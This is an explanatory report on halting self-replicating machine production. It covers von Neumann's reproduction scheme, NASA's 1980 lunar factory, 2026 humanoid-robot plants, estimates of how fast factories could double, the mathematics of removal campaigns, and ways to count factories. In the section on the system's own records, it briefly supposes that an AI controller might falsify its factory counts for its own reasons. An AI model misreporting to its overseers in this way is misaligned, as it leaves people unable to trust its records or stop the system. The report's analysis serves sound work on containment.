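# Stopping self-replicating machine production by counting its output and removing its factories

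## What self-replicating production is and how close today's factories come to it

A self-replicating production system is a set of machines that can make and assemble all or nearly all of its own equipment. An ordinary car plant makes cars at a rate that depends on its size, but a self-replicating plant can also make more production equipment, which can do the same, so output grows exponentially for as long as materials, energy and room last. Engineers have proposed such systems for mining the Moon and for filling deserts with solar cells, where shipping or building every machine separately would cost too much. Self-replication also makes these systems hard to stop, because whatever survives a shutdown may be able to grow back.

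Nobody has built a complete self-replicating production system. This section relies on a mathematical argument from the 1940s, an engineering study from 1980, and company announcements and press reports about factories where robots help make robots.

### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann began by asking whether machines, like living things, can reproduce without becoming simpler each generation. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of that machine as well as rules for building it. This suggests that each generation of machines should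 be simpler than the one before.

Von Neumann's imaginary machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts: girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut joints, and switches that pass signals. It catches a part, tests what kind it is, and joins it to others. To reproduce, the machine needs a description of itself and three devices that use that description.

The description, written φ(X), is a chain of rigid pieces that encodes in binary the steps for building some machine X. The constructor, A, builds X as it consumes φ(X) bit by bit. The copier, B, consumes any description it is given and produces two copies. The control, C, only switches A and B on in the right order, ties things together and cuts them loose. Von Neumann had the constructor work from a description rather than a specimen because a chain has a beginning and an end, which makes it easy to copy. The parts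 of a finished machine connect in all directions, so it would be hard for a copying device to keep track of which parts it had already listed.

One cycle then runs as follows. C has B turn the description into two. C has A build X, which uses up one of them. C ties the remaining description to X and releases the pair. Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. The system

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

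produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), and reproduction has taken place. The argument is not circular, since von Neumann defined A, B and C for an arbitrary X before he put them in its place.

Burks added that B must make three copies of the description if both parent and offspring are to be able to reproduce. If B makes only two, the constructor uses one and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again, even if it is mechanically perfect. The three devices can reproduce only in combination.

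Von Neumann assumed that the parts were already available and ignored energy. He acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window". This assumption can make self-replication trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. To judge any claim of machine self-replication, we therefore need to know how finished the parts were when the machine received them.

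### The NASA lunar factory

A summer study that NASA held at the University of Santa Clara in 1980, reported in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, tried to supply the missing half. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the study to a workshop the year before, where a working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. The job would take 6,000 years starting from a 100-ton payload of ordinary machinery, but less than 20 if the machinery copied itself. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, pressed the summer study's members to take full self-replication seriously, and four of them broke away to form a team to work on it.

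The chapter on *Feasibility* distinguishes five things a self-replicating machine might do. In production, the machine makes useful output and stays unchanged. In replication, it makes a complete physical copy of itself. Growth adds mass to the original machine but keeps its design. Evolution makes its structure or function more complex. Repair replaces or rearranges parts without changing the number, size or complexity of the machines. The difference between replication and growth matters for inspections because a plant that grows to twice its size has doubled its capacity, but an inspector who counts plants will still find one.

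The team's best-known design grows from a "seed", the smallest set of equipment from which the whole system can develop. The seed lands on the Moon with a mass of 100 tonnes and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. The team estimated the mass of the equipment as follows.

| Equipment | Work | Estimated mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining robots | dig, haul, level and fill | 4,400 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into floor slabs | 12,000 |
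| Chemical plant | extracts elements from soil | 15,300–76,400 |
| Fabrication shop | casts and finishes parts | 137–20,000 |
| Assembly robots | fit parts together | 83–1,150 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | store and move parts | 2,000 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | install and mend machines | 4,000 |
| Central computer | directs the work | 2,200 |
| Solar canopy | supplies electricity | 22,000 |
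| Navigation transponders | guide robots outside | 1,000 |

Material moves through the factory from the rim inwards and then out again. Mining robots strip soil from a circular pit around the factory and tip it into hoppers. The chemical plant separates the minerals with an electric field and leaches out the elements it needs with hydrofluoric acid. In the fabrication shop, a casting robot makes moulds, furnaces fill them with metal or molten basalt, and lasers cut the parts that need close tolerances. Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots build them into subassemblies, which they inspect, and mobile robots carry the subassemblies to the edge of the disc and install them as new machinery. The mining robots push the waste back into the inner side of the pit, where the paving robots can turn it into more floor. At the planned rate, the factory would make its own mass in new equipment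 in one working year.

The team called the design a proof of principle and these numbers crude. In the table, for example, the estimate for the fabrication shop varies more than a hundredfold. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had also concluded that a plant might supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own material needs. It would import the rest, chiefly light items that are hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings, which engineers call "vitamin" parts.

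A second design, by Georg von Tiesenhausen and a colleague, copies whole factories and keeps each one at a fixed size. In one version, every factory builds three replicas, then permanently stops replicating and makes products, so there are 40 factories after three generations.

The team also proposed to reach such a system in four stages. In the first, a robot arm would assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, copy its program into the duplicate and switch it on. The duplicate would then have to do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test. In the second stage, the robot would also build useful objects other than robots. In the third, it would receive only bars, ingots and sheets of metal, and would have to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In the fourth, it would receive only soil and ore. NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund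 any of this, but real factories can still be measured against the four stages.

### Factories and product machines

In von Tiesenhausen's design, parts go from the workshop to one of two stores, one for building new factories and the other for the product line. Von Neumann had made the same separation on paper. He added a machine D to the system's description, so that the system made a D with every copy of itself. D could be any machine, and it played no part in reproduction. He noted that a random error in D's section of the description passes harmlessly to later generations, which go on making an altered D, while an error in the section for A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce.

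In this report, a factory is equipment that can make more production equipment. A product machine is something a factory makes, such as a robot or a drone, and by default it cannot build a factory. Most manufacturing fits this distinction, since an assembly line can make automobiles but no number of automobiles will make an assembly line. Sceptics of machine reproduction used to cite this as an argument against it, but the argument fails because an assembly line might make assembly lines. "Factory" can also refer to a group of machines taken together because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, a plant could replicate even if none of the machines inside it could copy itself.

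Growth comes from the factories. A single factory may produce a very large number of drones even if it starts with none, but without a factory, a stock of ten thousand drones can only shrink. How much this helps anyone who wants to halt production depends on what the machines the factories make can do, and there are three cases to distinguish.

If only factories can reproduce, closing them all ends growth at once, however many product machines remain. Those machines may be dangerous, and someone will have to collect them or wait for them to wear out, but their number will not grow.

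If instead every machine can reproduce, as von Neumann's floating automaton can, then every machine is also a factory. Removing the factories means removing every machine, and a single overlooked one with access to parts can restart the whole population.

In the difficult case between these two, no product machine can copy itself, but a group of them can rebuild a lost factory. In NASA's landing plan, robots come out of the landing pod, put up a temporary solar array, level the ground, lay the floor, move the computer into place and then erect the canopy and the workshops from packed equipment. The job takes a year. Robots with those skills could do it again after somebody destroyed the first factory, if they still had the instructions and either a set of packed equipment or the means to make one. Removing the factories would then delay production, and the length of the delay would depend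 on what the robots had left to work with.

A population of machines can move from one case to another without anyone redesigning the machines. A robot that carries boxes belongs in the same case as the drones, but it might not if it had better software and a supply of machine tools. General-purpose humanoid robots therefore matter here in a way that welding arms do not.

### What exists in 2026

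The factory that comes closest to the slogan "robots build robots" opened in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. It belongs to UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes. These are design figures. Diario TI's *Con tecnología de Siemens, UBTECH inaugura una fábrica* notes that no count of finished robots from the plant was available yet, and that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year.

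In UBTECH's humanoid robot factory, humanoids do only part of the work. According to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), they unload pallets and stack, load and carry material. Final assembly relies on other equipment: collaborative robot arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assisted manipulators, which are lifting aids that a person normally steers. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the orders and distributes the material.

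Reports disagree about how many people the plant needs. Exame's *China abre 1ª fábrica do mundo que produz um robô humanoide* (2026) describes robot arms working alongside human operators in final assembly. Three days later, the same magazine's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a fábrica chinesa* (2026) reported that the machines there work with little or no human supervision. The first account is more believable. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) also describes people and machines working together, and adds that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone, a figure the company would have good reason to publish if the factory needed almost no workers.

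The Liuzhou plant's parts come from elsewhere. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* reports that UBTECH's managers credit their pace to China's suppliers of gears, actuators and sensors. Liuzhou has not clearly passed the first stage on NASA's scale, since no published account describes a robot there assembling a complete copy of itself, even from finished parts. The plant does make some of its own transport robots, which are a small share of its equipment.

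An older Japanese example arguably went further. In 1980 the robot maker Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that it would have only 100 supervisory staff. The plant opened in January 1981, failed commercially and closed. Fanuc revived the idea in 1998 with a two-armed robot that used a vision sensor and six force sensors to assemble smaller robots, while another part of the factory assembled the larger ones automatically. Freitas and Merkle called the robots there effectively self-replicating, "given parts", which is a major qualification because it leaves out making the parts. They also observed that in 2004 people still did most electromechanical assembly in industry by hand, including routing wiring harnesses.

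There is little evidence that other new production lines run without people. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports that a Chinese factory run by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision completes a humanoid every 30 minutes through 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps. The article does not say whether people or machines carry out these steps. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing humanoids in the workshop of the two companies' joint venture. People also design the robots, maintain the lines and run the firms that supply the parts.

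Laboratory demonstrations have achieved true replication, but only from specially prepared parts. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose shook a tray of specially shaped wooden blocks, and a linked pair caused loose neighbours to link up in the same way. The chemist Homer Jacobson did something similar with model railway cars. "Self-Replication from Random Parts", published in *Nature* in 2005 by Saul Griffith and colleagues, describes a short string of electronic units that drifted on an air table and assembled a copy of itself from loose units. Each loose unit already contained its own processor and latches. All three demonstrations show that copying works, but the experimenters had put the difficult manufacturing into the parts.

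No complete self-replicating production system exists, and no factory known to the public is near the third of NASA's stages, at which a system makes its own parts and the machines for making them. The closest thing is the industrial economy as a whole, which still needs people at nearly every step to reproduce itself. The NASA team noted that machine economies that include people can also replicate. The industrial economy is adding robots quickly. Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* cites official figures of 635,056 industrial robots made in China from January to July 2026, up 28.5 per cent on a year earlier.

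### Where the worry about stopping such systems came from

People feared self-replicating machines before anyone had designed one. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery because a scholar persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving and would come to rule them. The scholar considers the objection that machines do not reproduce, since a thimble is made by a machine and never makes another thimble. He replies that many living things depend on others to reproduce, and that machines depend on people in the same way.

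The artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", have the same weakness. They kill nearly all of humanity and then discover that they cannot replace themselves, because a human character has burnt the formula for making them (the description, in von Neumann's terms).

The physicist Freeman Dyson was more hopeful. In 1970 he imagined a self-replicating plant on Saturn's moon Enceladus that would send ice to Mars, and another that would spread solar power across a desert on Earth. In a 1972 lecture in London, he described self-reproducing machinery as one of the technologies that might carry people into space. When Frosch promoted the idea to a San Francisco audience in 1979, he credited Dyson with it. The NASA team that followed assumed in one of its designs that people could override the controls from outside at any time, but it also asked whether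 a sufficiently capable system would remain "unpluggable".

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by K. Eric Drexler, brought the danger of self-replicating machines to a wide public. Drexler was thinking mainly of molecule-sized replicators, and he called large mechanical ones "clanking replicators" to distinguish them. He warned that a replicator that escaped control might multiply faster than anyone could act against it.

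## Estimate how fast the system grows and how fast it must be removed

A campaign to close factories succeeds only if people take them out of service faster than the remaining ones make new ones. No complete self-replicating system exists, so nobody has measured how fast one grows. We estimate its growth from production statistics for ordinary robots and from economic models of a fully automated economy. The other results in this section are calculated from the doubling time and are only as accurate as the value we use.

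### The published doubling times

The slowest estimate describes the robot industry as it is now. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, find that annual robot output doubles about every three years on average. Between 2022 and 2025, output doubled every 6 months for humanoids (from a tiny base), every 10 months for four-legged robots, every 33 for drones and every 42 for wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners. Output grew most slowly for robotic arms, which do most of the factory work and are the closest of these machines to production equipment. It doubled every 98 months, or about eight years.

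Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots build robots, so their three-year figure applies to an industry that people run. They also looked at sudden jumps in demand. American tank output in the Second World War was already growing 2.6-fold a year and then grew 4.5-fold as car plants switched to military vehicles. They infer from such cases that output of established robot types could double every 10 to 16 months. But converting a car plant increases tank output without adding a plant, so a surge in robot output does not show that factories are multiplying.

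Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate a first doubling time of about a year for factories that need no workers. They reach this figure by two methods in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 the physical capital of US manufacturing was worth about twice the value the sector added that year. If all the value added had gone into new capital, the capital would have doubled in about two years. The calculation leaves out wages, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to make up for this, and they think AI management might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

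The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. However, today's price covers only a small share of the factory that made the robot, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. For everything to double in one year, the factory must pay for itself in one year, which makes its share of the robot's cost ten times larger. This correction lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. Their main text gives a first doubling "on the order of a year", while the appendix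 ends with "a few years".

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the whole supply chain instead of a single ratio. The first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can grow together:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

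Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the output that industries use up in making other things, and Dx replaces equipment that wears out. Bx is all the equipment needed to produce x, so gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The highest g that balances the equation is called the von Neumann growth rate. Growing at this rate leaves nothing for people to consume.

Binder then subtracts the costs that the simplest version leaves out. The table shows his growth rates converted to doubling times. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

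| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with plants staffed day and night (years) | Doubling time with no stoppages at all (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Some output consumed by people | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the doubling time at roughly one year, or 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output. All these figures assume an AI that can do any work people do, and he says current systems are not close to that.

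The agreement on one year is weaker evidence than it would be if the two calculations were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between output and capital, and both calculations use US government accounts of much the same industries. NASA's lunar factory would also have made its own mass in a year, but that was a planned rate.

### Slow starts and faster later stages

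A one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy, which makes too little of these for such fast growth. Binder finds that energy output, his best single measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. Output of machinery and primary metals would double within months because it starts so low, so anyone who watched only electricity use would notice the growth late.

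The same part includes a simpler model of a small automated sector that receives investment from the ordinary economy. Outside investment makes the sector large sooner but does not change its long-run growth rate. Total output doubles in about five years if the sector receives 13 per cent of national income a year, and in about twelve years if it receives 0.1 per cent. Cutting off outside money therefore delays growth, but stops it only if the system also needs something it cannot make.

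Later doublings could be faster even with familiar technology. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models factories with production methods that suit cheap robot labour. They omit offices and other facilities for people, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more labour in place of expensive machinery. The model can also use methods from as far back as 1947, when American industry needed less capital for each unit of output. These changes reduce his central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing facilities for people and much less confident about the others.

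Forethought argues that growth would also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles some number of times. If robots become half as expensive to make, each robot can help make new ones twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

By their figure for the economy as a whole, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. After about five years and three months there would be 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take six weeks. The series would reach infinity after six years, so some physical limit must end it first. The calculation is most useful as a warning that removal crews large enough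 for the first year's growth may be far too small by the fifth.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest that complex machines might eventually double in days or weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that animals eat compounds that other organisms have already made, while machines must extract metals from rock, which takes far more energy per kilogram. Davidson pointed to duckweed, which makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The reader answered that duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it doesn't refine ore. This is a good reason to doubt that the comparison applies to machines made of steel and copper. Davidson also accepted another reader's point that biology does not set a maximum speed, since engineers might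 do better than evolution.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for a physical limit on growth. An energy system must generate as much energy as it took to build before it can supply the energy for a copy of itself. Binder designs a solar power system that lasts one year instead of twenty-five and uses as little material as possible. Even with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines included, it generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. When he adds the factories that make the system and the delays in its supply chain, the shortest possible doubling time for his designs is between about ten days and a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell not yet used on a large scale. The limit also covers only energy production, and Binder thinks that chips, robots and vehicles could slow growth more.

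### Objections to the fast estimates

Several objections concern how long things take to build. Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and feasibility work, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson replied that the doubling time can be shorter than three years even if a mine takes three years to build. If everything else doubles each year, the owners can build enough mines in each three-year cycle to raise mining capacity eightfold.

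Davidson's reply is correct, but it means that a system must start building mines for an industry eight times its present size. Binder's tests in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggest that it could do this for metals without slowing much. When he assumes that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc takes ten times as much capital, the growth rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. The same change for oil and gas cuts it to 0.41. The reply works less well for exploration. Demand would grow a thousandfold over a decade of yearly doublings, so the system would have to rely on deposits that people had already found.

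Factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière report 6 to 9 months for a fast project in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Binder estimates that the average piece of a building sits unused for half the construction time. A two-year project therefore causes an average delay of one year, which in his model lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60 a year and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 14.

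Delays matter more when growth is faster. In the toy model that Binder uses to explain this in the third part of his series, each unit of capital makes k units of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work after a delay L. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k e^(−gL)

With k = 2 and no construction delay, capital doubles every 4.2 months. A six-month delay raises this to 7.3 months. If the machines then become twice as productive, the doubling time falls to 4.9 months, compared with 2.1 months without the delay. Estimates that capital doubles in weeks must therefore assume both very short construction times and very productive machines.

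Missing suppliers are a more serious problem for the estimates. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced computer chips could limit the whole system because their factories and equipment take so long to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by expanding the chip industry early, though he said he had not investigated the question in detail. The commenter replied that this depends on whether much higher spending can make up for the long lead times of such a complex industry, and still found a chip bottleneck plausible. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* similarly argued that tooling and supply chains had always been the bottleneck in manufacturing generally.

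The input-output method cannot settle this dispute, because it measures each industry's output in dollars, as if all its products were interchangeable. It also starts from the U.S. economy, which already has nearly every kind of supplier. A smaller system that lacked even one kind would grow only as fast as it could obtain the parts that supplier makes.

Present solar technology would also slow growth. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited research showing that solar panels take one to four years to return the energy used to make them. Binder's figures in the fourth part of the series partly support this objection, since he calculates that an automated economy running on today's solar panels would double about every 17 months. His estimate of a doubling time of weeks depends on the redesigned system.

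Some economists doubt that everything can be automated. Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so poor machine performance on some tasks limits total output. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of people. During that growth the system would still depend on human workers, which would give anyone trying to stop it an advantage that the growth figures do not measure.

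The economy today also reinvests only about a fifth of what it produces. Davidson acknowledged that if this continued, robots would take five times as long to double as he and Hadshar estimated. But an automated system with no owners to provide for could reinvest everything, so assuming full reinvestment is safer for someone who wants to be sure of stopping it.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his work shows that explosive growth is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the estimates as forecasts, but it matters less here because people planning a shutdown need to know how fast the system might grow if someone built it. One year is a reasonable figure for a first calculation, as long as the plan also allows for much faster growth.

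### The removal condition

Let F be the number of factories and r their growth rate after subtracting those that wear out. If the number doubles in D years when nobody intervenes, then

r = ln 2 / D

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The removal rate, h, is the share of existing factories that crews take out of service per year. The number of factories then changes at the rate

dF/dt = (r − h)F

and it falls only if h is greater than r. With a one-year doubling time, the removal rate must exceed 0.693 a year. If the crews instead made a single sweep at the end of each year, they would have to remove more than half of the factories each time.

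If the removal rate barely exceeds the growth rate, the campaign will be long. At a removal rate of 1 a year, reducing 100 factories to one would take about 15 years, compared with about three and a half years at a rate of 2 a year.

A removal rate is a share, but real crews can dismantle only a certain number of factories. If they can dismantle C factories a year, then

dF/dt = rF − C

Starting from F₀ factories, the number after t years is

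F(t) = C/r + (F₀ − C/r)e^(rt)

If F₀ is greater than C/r, the second term is positive and grows, so the crews lose. If F₀ is smaller than C/r, the second term is negative and pulls the number down to zero after

T = (1/r) ln[(C/r) / (C/r − F₀)]

years. Success therefore depends on starting while there are still fewer than C/r factories.

Suppose a system has 100 factories and doubles every year, and crews can dismantle 100 factories a year. The crews can shrink the system only if they start before it reaches 100/0.693, or about 144 factories. The table shows the results for different start times.

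| Start of removal | Factories at the start | Time to remove them all | Factories dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 1.7 years | 170 |
| In six months | 141 | 5.7 years | 566 |
| In one year | 200 | Never | — |

The crews have to dismantle more factories than existed at the start because the remaining ones keep building new ones. A six-month delay more than triples the length of the campaign. The crews can remove every factory only if they start within a little over six months. After a year's delay, the factories add about 139 a year while the crews remove 100, and the gap widens.

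A campaign that starts close to the limit can also fail if the estimated doubling time is slightly wrong. If there are 141 factories and the true doubling time is eleven and a half months instead of twelve, the limit falls to 138 and the crews fall behind. Published estimates differ by far more than two weeks. The next table shows how the limit for the same crews changes with the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Case it might represent | Growth rate per year | Most factories the crews can eliminate |
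|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Robot output today | 0.23 | 433 |
| 1 year | First fully automated factories | 0.69 | 144 |
| 6 months | Existing methods chosen for cheap robot labour | 1.4 | 72 |
| 1 month | Slow end of Binder's limit for advanced solar power | 8.3 | 12 |

If the same 100 factories doubled every six months, the crews could not dismantle them fast enough. They would need to dismantle more than 139 a year to make the number fall, or more than 832 a year if the doubling time were one month.

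### Why destroying the machines does not stop growth

Product machines, such as drones, may be easier to find than factories and may be doing the damage. Destroying them can reduce the harm for a while, but it does not change the growth rate if factories survive.

Suppose that each factory makes 1,000 machines a year and that a machine lasts two years on average, so that half the stock wears out per year. Let M be the number of machines. Then

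dM/dt = 1000F − 0.5M

While the factories grow at rate r, the number of machines per factory settles at

1000 / (0.5 + r)

With a one-year doubling time this is about 838 machines per factory. A hundred factories would have about 83,800 machines.

If a military campaign destroys machines at a rate of 5 per machine per year, each machine has about a one-in-three chance of being destroyed each month. Its average life falls from two years to about 66 days, and the long-run ratio becomes 1000/(5.5 + r), or about 161 machines per factory.

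At first the campaign reduces the number of machines by two-thirds, to about 27,000 in just under seven months. Then the number starts to rise, because the factories are still doubling every year. About 2.4 years after the campaign began, there are as many machines as at the start, and more than five times as many factories. From then on the number of machines doubles every year. The campaign keeps destroying about four-fifths of the machines the factories make, so the number it has to destroy also doubles every year.

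Destroying machines may still be worthwhile to protect people while crews close the factories, but it cannot replace closing them.

### When machines can rebuild factories

The comparison changes if product machines can join together to build a factory, as NASA's landing robots might have done. Let q be the number of factories that one machine, on average, helps to build per year. If a thousand machines working together can build one factory a year, then q is 0.001. Let p be the number of machines each factory makes per year, and b the rate at which machines are lost to wear and destruction combined. Finally, let a be the rate at which factories would decline without help from the machines, so that a = h − r. The two populations then change as follows:

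dF/dt = −aF + qM

dM/dt = pF − bM

We can find the condition for success by following one factory through a full cycle. The factory and the other factories descended from it make p/a machines before the line dies out. Each of those machines builds q/b factories in its lifetime. The whole population shrinks only if each factory leads to fewer than one new factory in this way:

(p/a) × (q/b) < 1, or ab > pq

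Both a and b must be positive. If crews remove factories more slowly than factories copy themselves, a is negative, and the growth will continue no matter how many machines the crews destroy.

With p = 1,000 and q = 0.001, pq equals 1. Suppose that crews remove factories at a rate of 1 a year, which was enough when machines could not build. With a at 0.31 and b at 0.5, ab is only 0.15, well below pq, so the number of factories still doubles about every 14 months. To stop the growth by closing factories alone, the crews would need a removal rate above 2.7 a year, so that the average factory survived less than four and a half months.

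Destroying machines is now useful. If the military campaign also destroys them at a rate of 5 a year, b rises to 5.5 and the required removal rate for factories falls to about 0.88 a year. The campaign can then succeed even if factories survive for nearly 14 months on average. Whether to attack the machines as well therefore depends on q, which can change if the machines receive new software or tools.

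If every machine can copy itself, the first removal condition applies to all of them, so the crews in the example would face 83,800 targets instead of 100.

### Construction, search and other things these models leave out

The models include only working factories. If a factory takes six months to build and the number of working factories doubles every year, then for every 100 working factories about 41 more are under construction. If crews close the 100 but leave the building sites alone, dozens of new factories may open over the next six months, provided machines elsewhere can finish them.

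The models also assume that crews always know where the factories are. In practice, the last factories are likely to be the hardest to find. Suppose the crews can dismantle 100 factories a year when there are plenty of them, but only 50 a year when 20 remain, because they spend more time searching. The largest population they can reduce then falls from 144 factories to 124. A six-month delay, after which the crews could still succeed in the simpler model, now leads to failure.

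The equations treat factories as identical. A real system might include one plant that makes a part all the others need, and closing it could slow growth more than closing dozens of assembly plants. The equations also allow fractions of a factory, which makes removing the last few factories look easier than it is. A single surviving factory with a one-year doubling time would become 100 factories in under seven years.

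The growth rate may also change. Shortages would lower it, and Forethought's experience curves would raise it. Factories might also spread out or hide once removal began.

The crews may also be able to expand, which the calculation so far leaves out. If their capacity starts at C and grows at a rate g, lower than r, the limit rises from C/r to C/(r − g). Crews that start at 100 factories a year and grow at a rate of 0.3 a year could eliminate as many as 254. They could start a year late, with 200 factories already running, and still finish in just under four years. By then they would be dismantling factories at more than three times their original rate.

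## Count the factories and the machines they have made

Before crews can plan a removal campaign, they need an inventory of how many factories exist, how many product machines the factories have made, where both are, and how much material nobody can trace. The campaign can work only if the crews can eliminate every factory, and the crews in the earlier example can eliminate at most 144. If they count 120 but have missed one factory in five, there are 150, and the campaign will fail. The number of product machines shows how much collecting will remain after the factories close. Someone may have used the missing material to build a factory that is not on the list.

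The methods below come from a NASA design study, Allied intelligence work in the Second World War, biology, nuclear inspection and the search for Iraq's missiles. The drones and factories in the worked examples are invented.

### The system's own records

Georg von Tiesenhausen's *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), a sequel to his lunar design, says that to run a field of identical factories, a controller needs a running count of the factories, the field's growth rate and its current production rate. The controller uses these figures to stop growth when the field reaches its planned capacity. Where several fields make different products, a higher level of control balances materials and power between them. Each factory also has an accounting package that tracks operations and transport, and it compares incoming signals with a model of its normal state.

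Anyone who obtained these records would have most of an inventory. They might also find the field-level records in one place, because the replicas receive only the programs they need to run themselves, and only the first factory has the supervisory program. Crews should therefore copy the first factory's records before switching it off.

The categories in the records may be out of date, however. Von Tiesenhausen suggests that a factory could dismantle its reproductive machinery once it has made enough copies, and that the controller could later convert part of the production plant back to reproduction. A plant listed as making only drones might then become a factory again. An inventory should list what each plant makes now and what its equipment could make.

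A more serious difficulty is that the controller running production also writes the records. These may be wrong because the controller is faulty or because its owner wants to understate the number of factories. An AI controller might also have its own reasons to understate the number. Audit trails would make past entries harder to alter, but they would not reveal a factory that never reported to the system. Inspectors therefore need evidence from sources other than the controller.

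### Serial numbers

Manufacturers number their machines to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. A few captured machines can therefore show roughly how many the manufacturer has made. Suppose that it numbers them in order from 1, and that inspectors have k of them, the highest numbered m. They estimate the total as

N = m + m/k − 1

If inspectors capture five drones and the highest number is 60, the estimate is 60 + 12 − 1, or 71. The formula estimates the gap above the highest number from the gaps below it. The 55 missing numbers below 60 form five gaps, one below each captured number, with an average length of 11. The gap above 60 should be about as long on average, so the inspectors add 11 to 60. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) describes this formula as the best linear unbiased estimator, which means that it is right on average and varies less than any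 other linear formula with that property.

An estimate from five machines is still rough. If the manufacturer had built 108 drones, there would be almost a 5 per cent chance that five picked at random all had numbers of 60 or below. If inspectors had 20 drones with the same highest number, the estimate would be 62, and the chance of all 20 having numbers of 60 or below would be under 5 per cent if the manufacturer had built just 69.

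The Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began using serial numbers in early 1943 to estimate German arms production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work and compares its results with German records that became available after the war. The analysts started with about 2,000 tyres from crashed aircraft and captured supply dumps. Each tyre had a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year it was made. Some of the codes were easy to break. Dunlop, for example, represented the twelve months with the letters of "Dunlop Arbeit" in reverse order.

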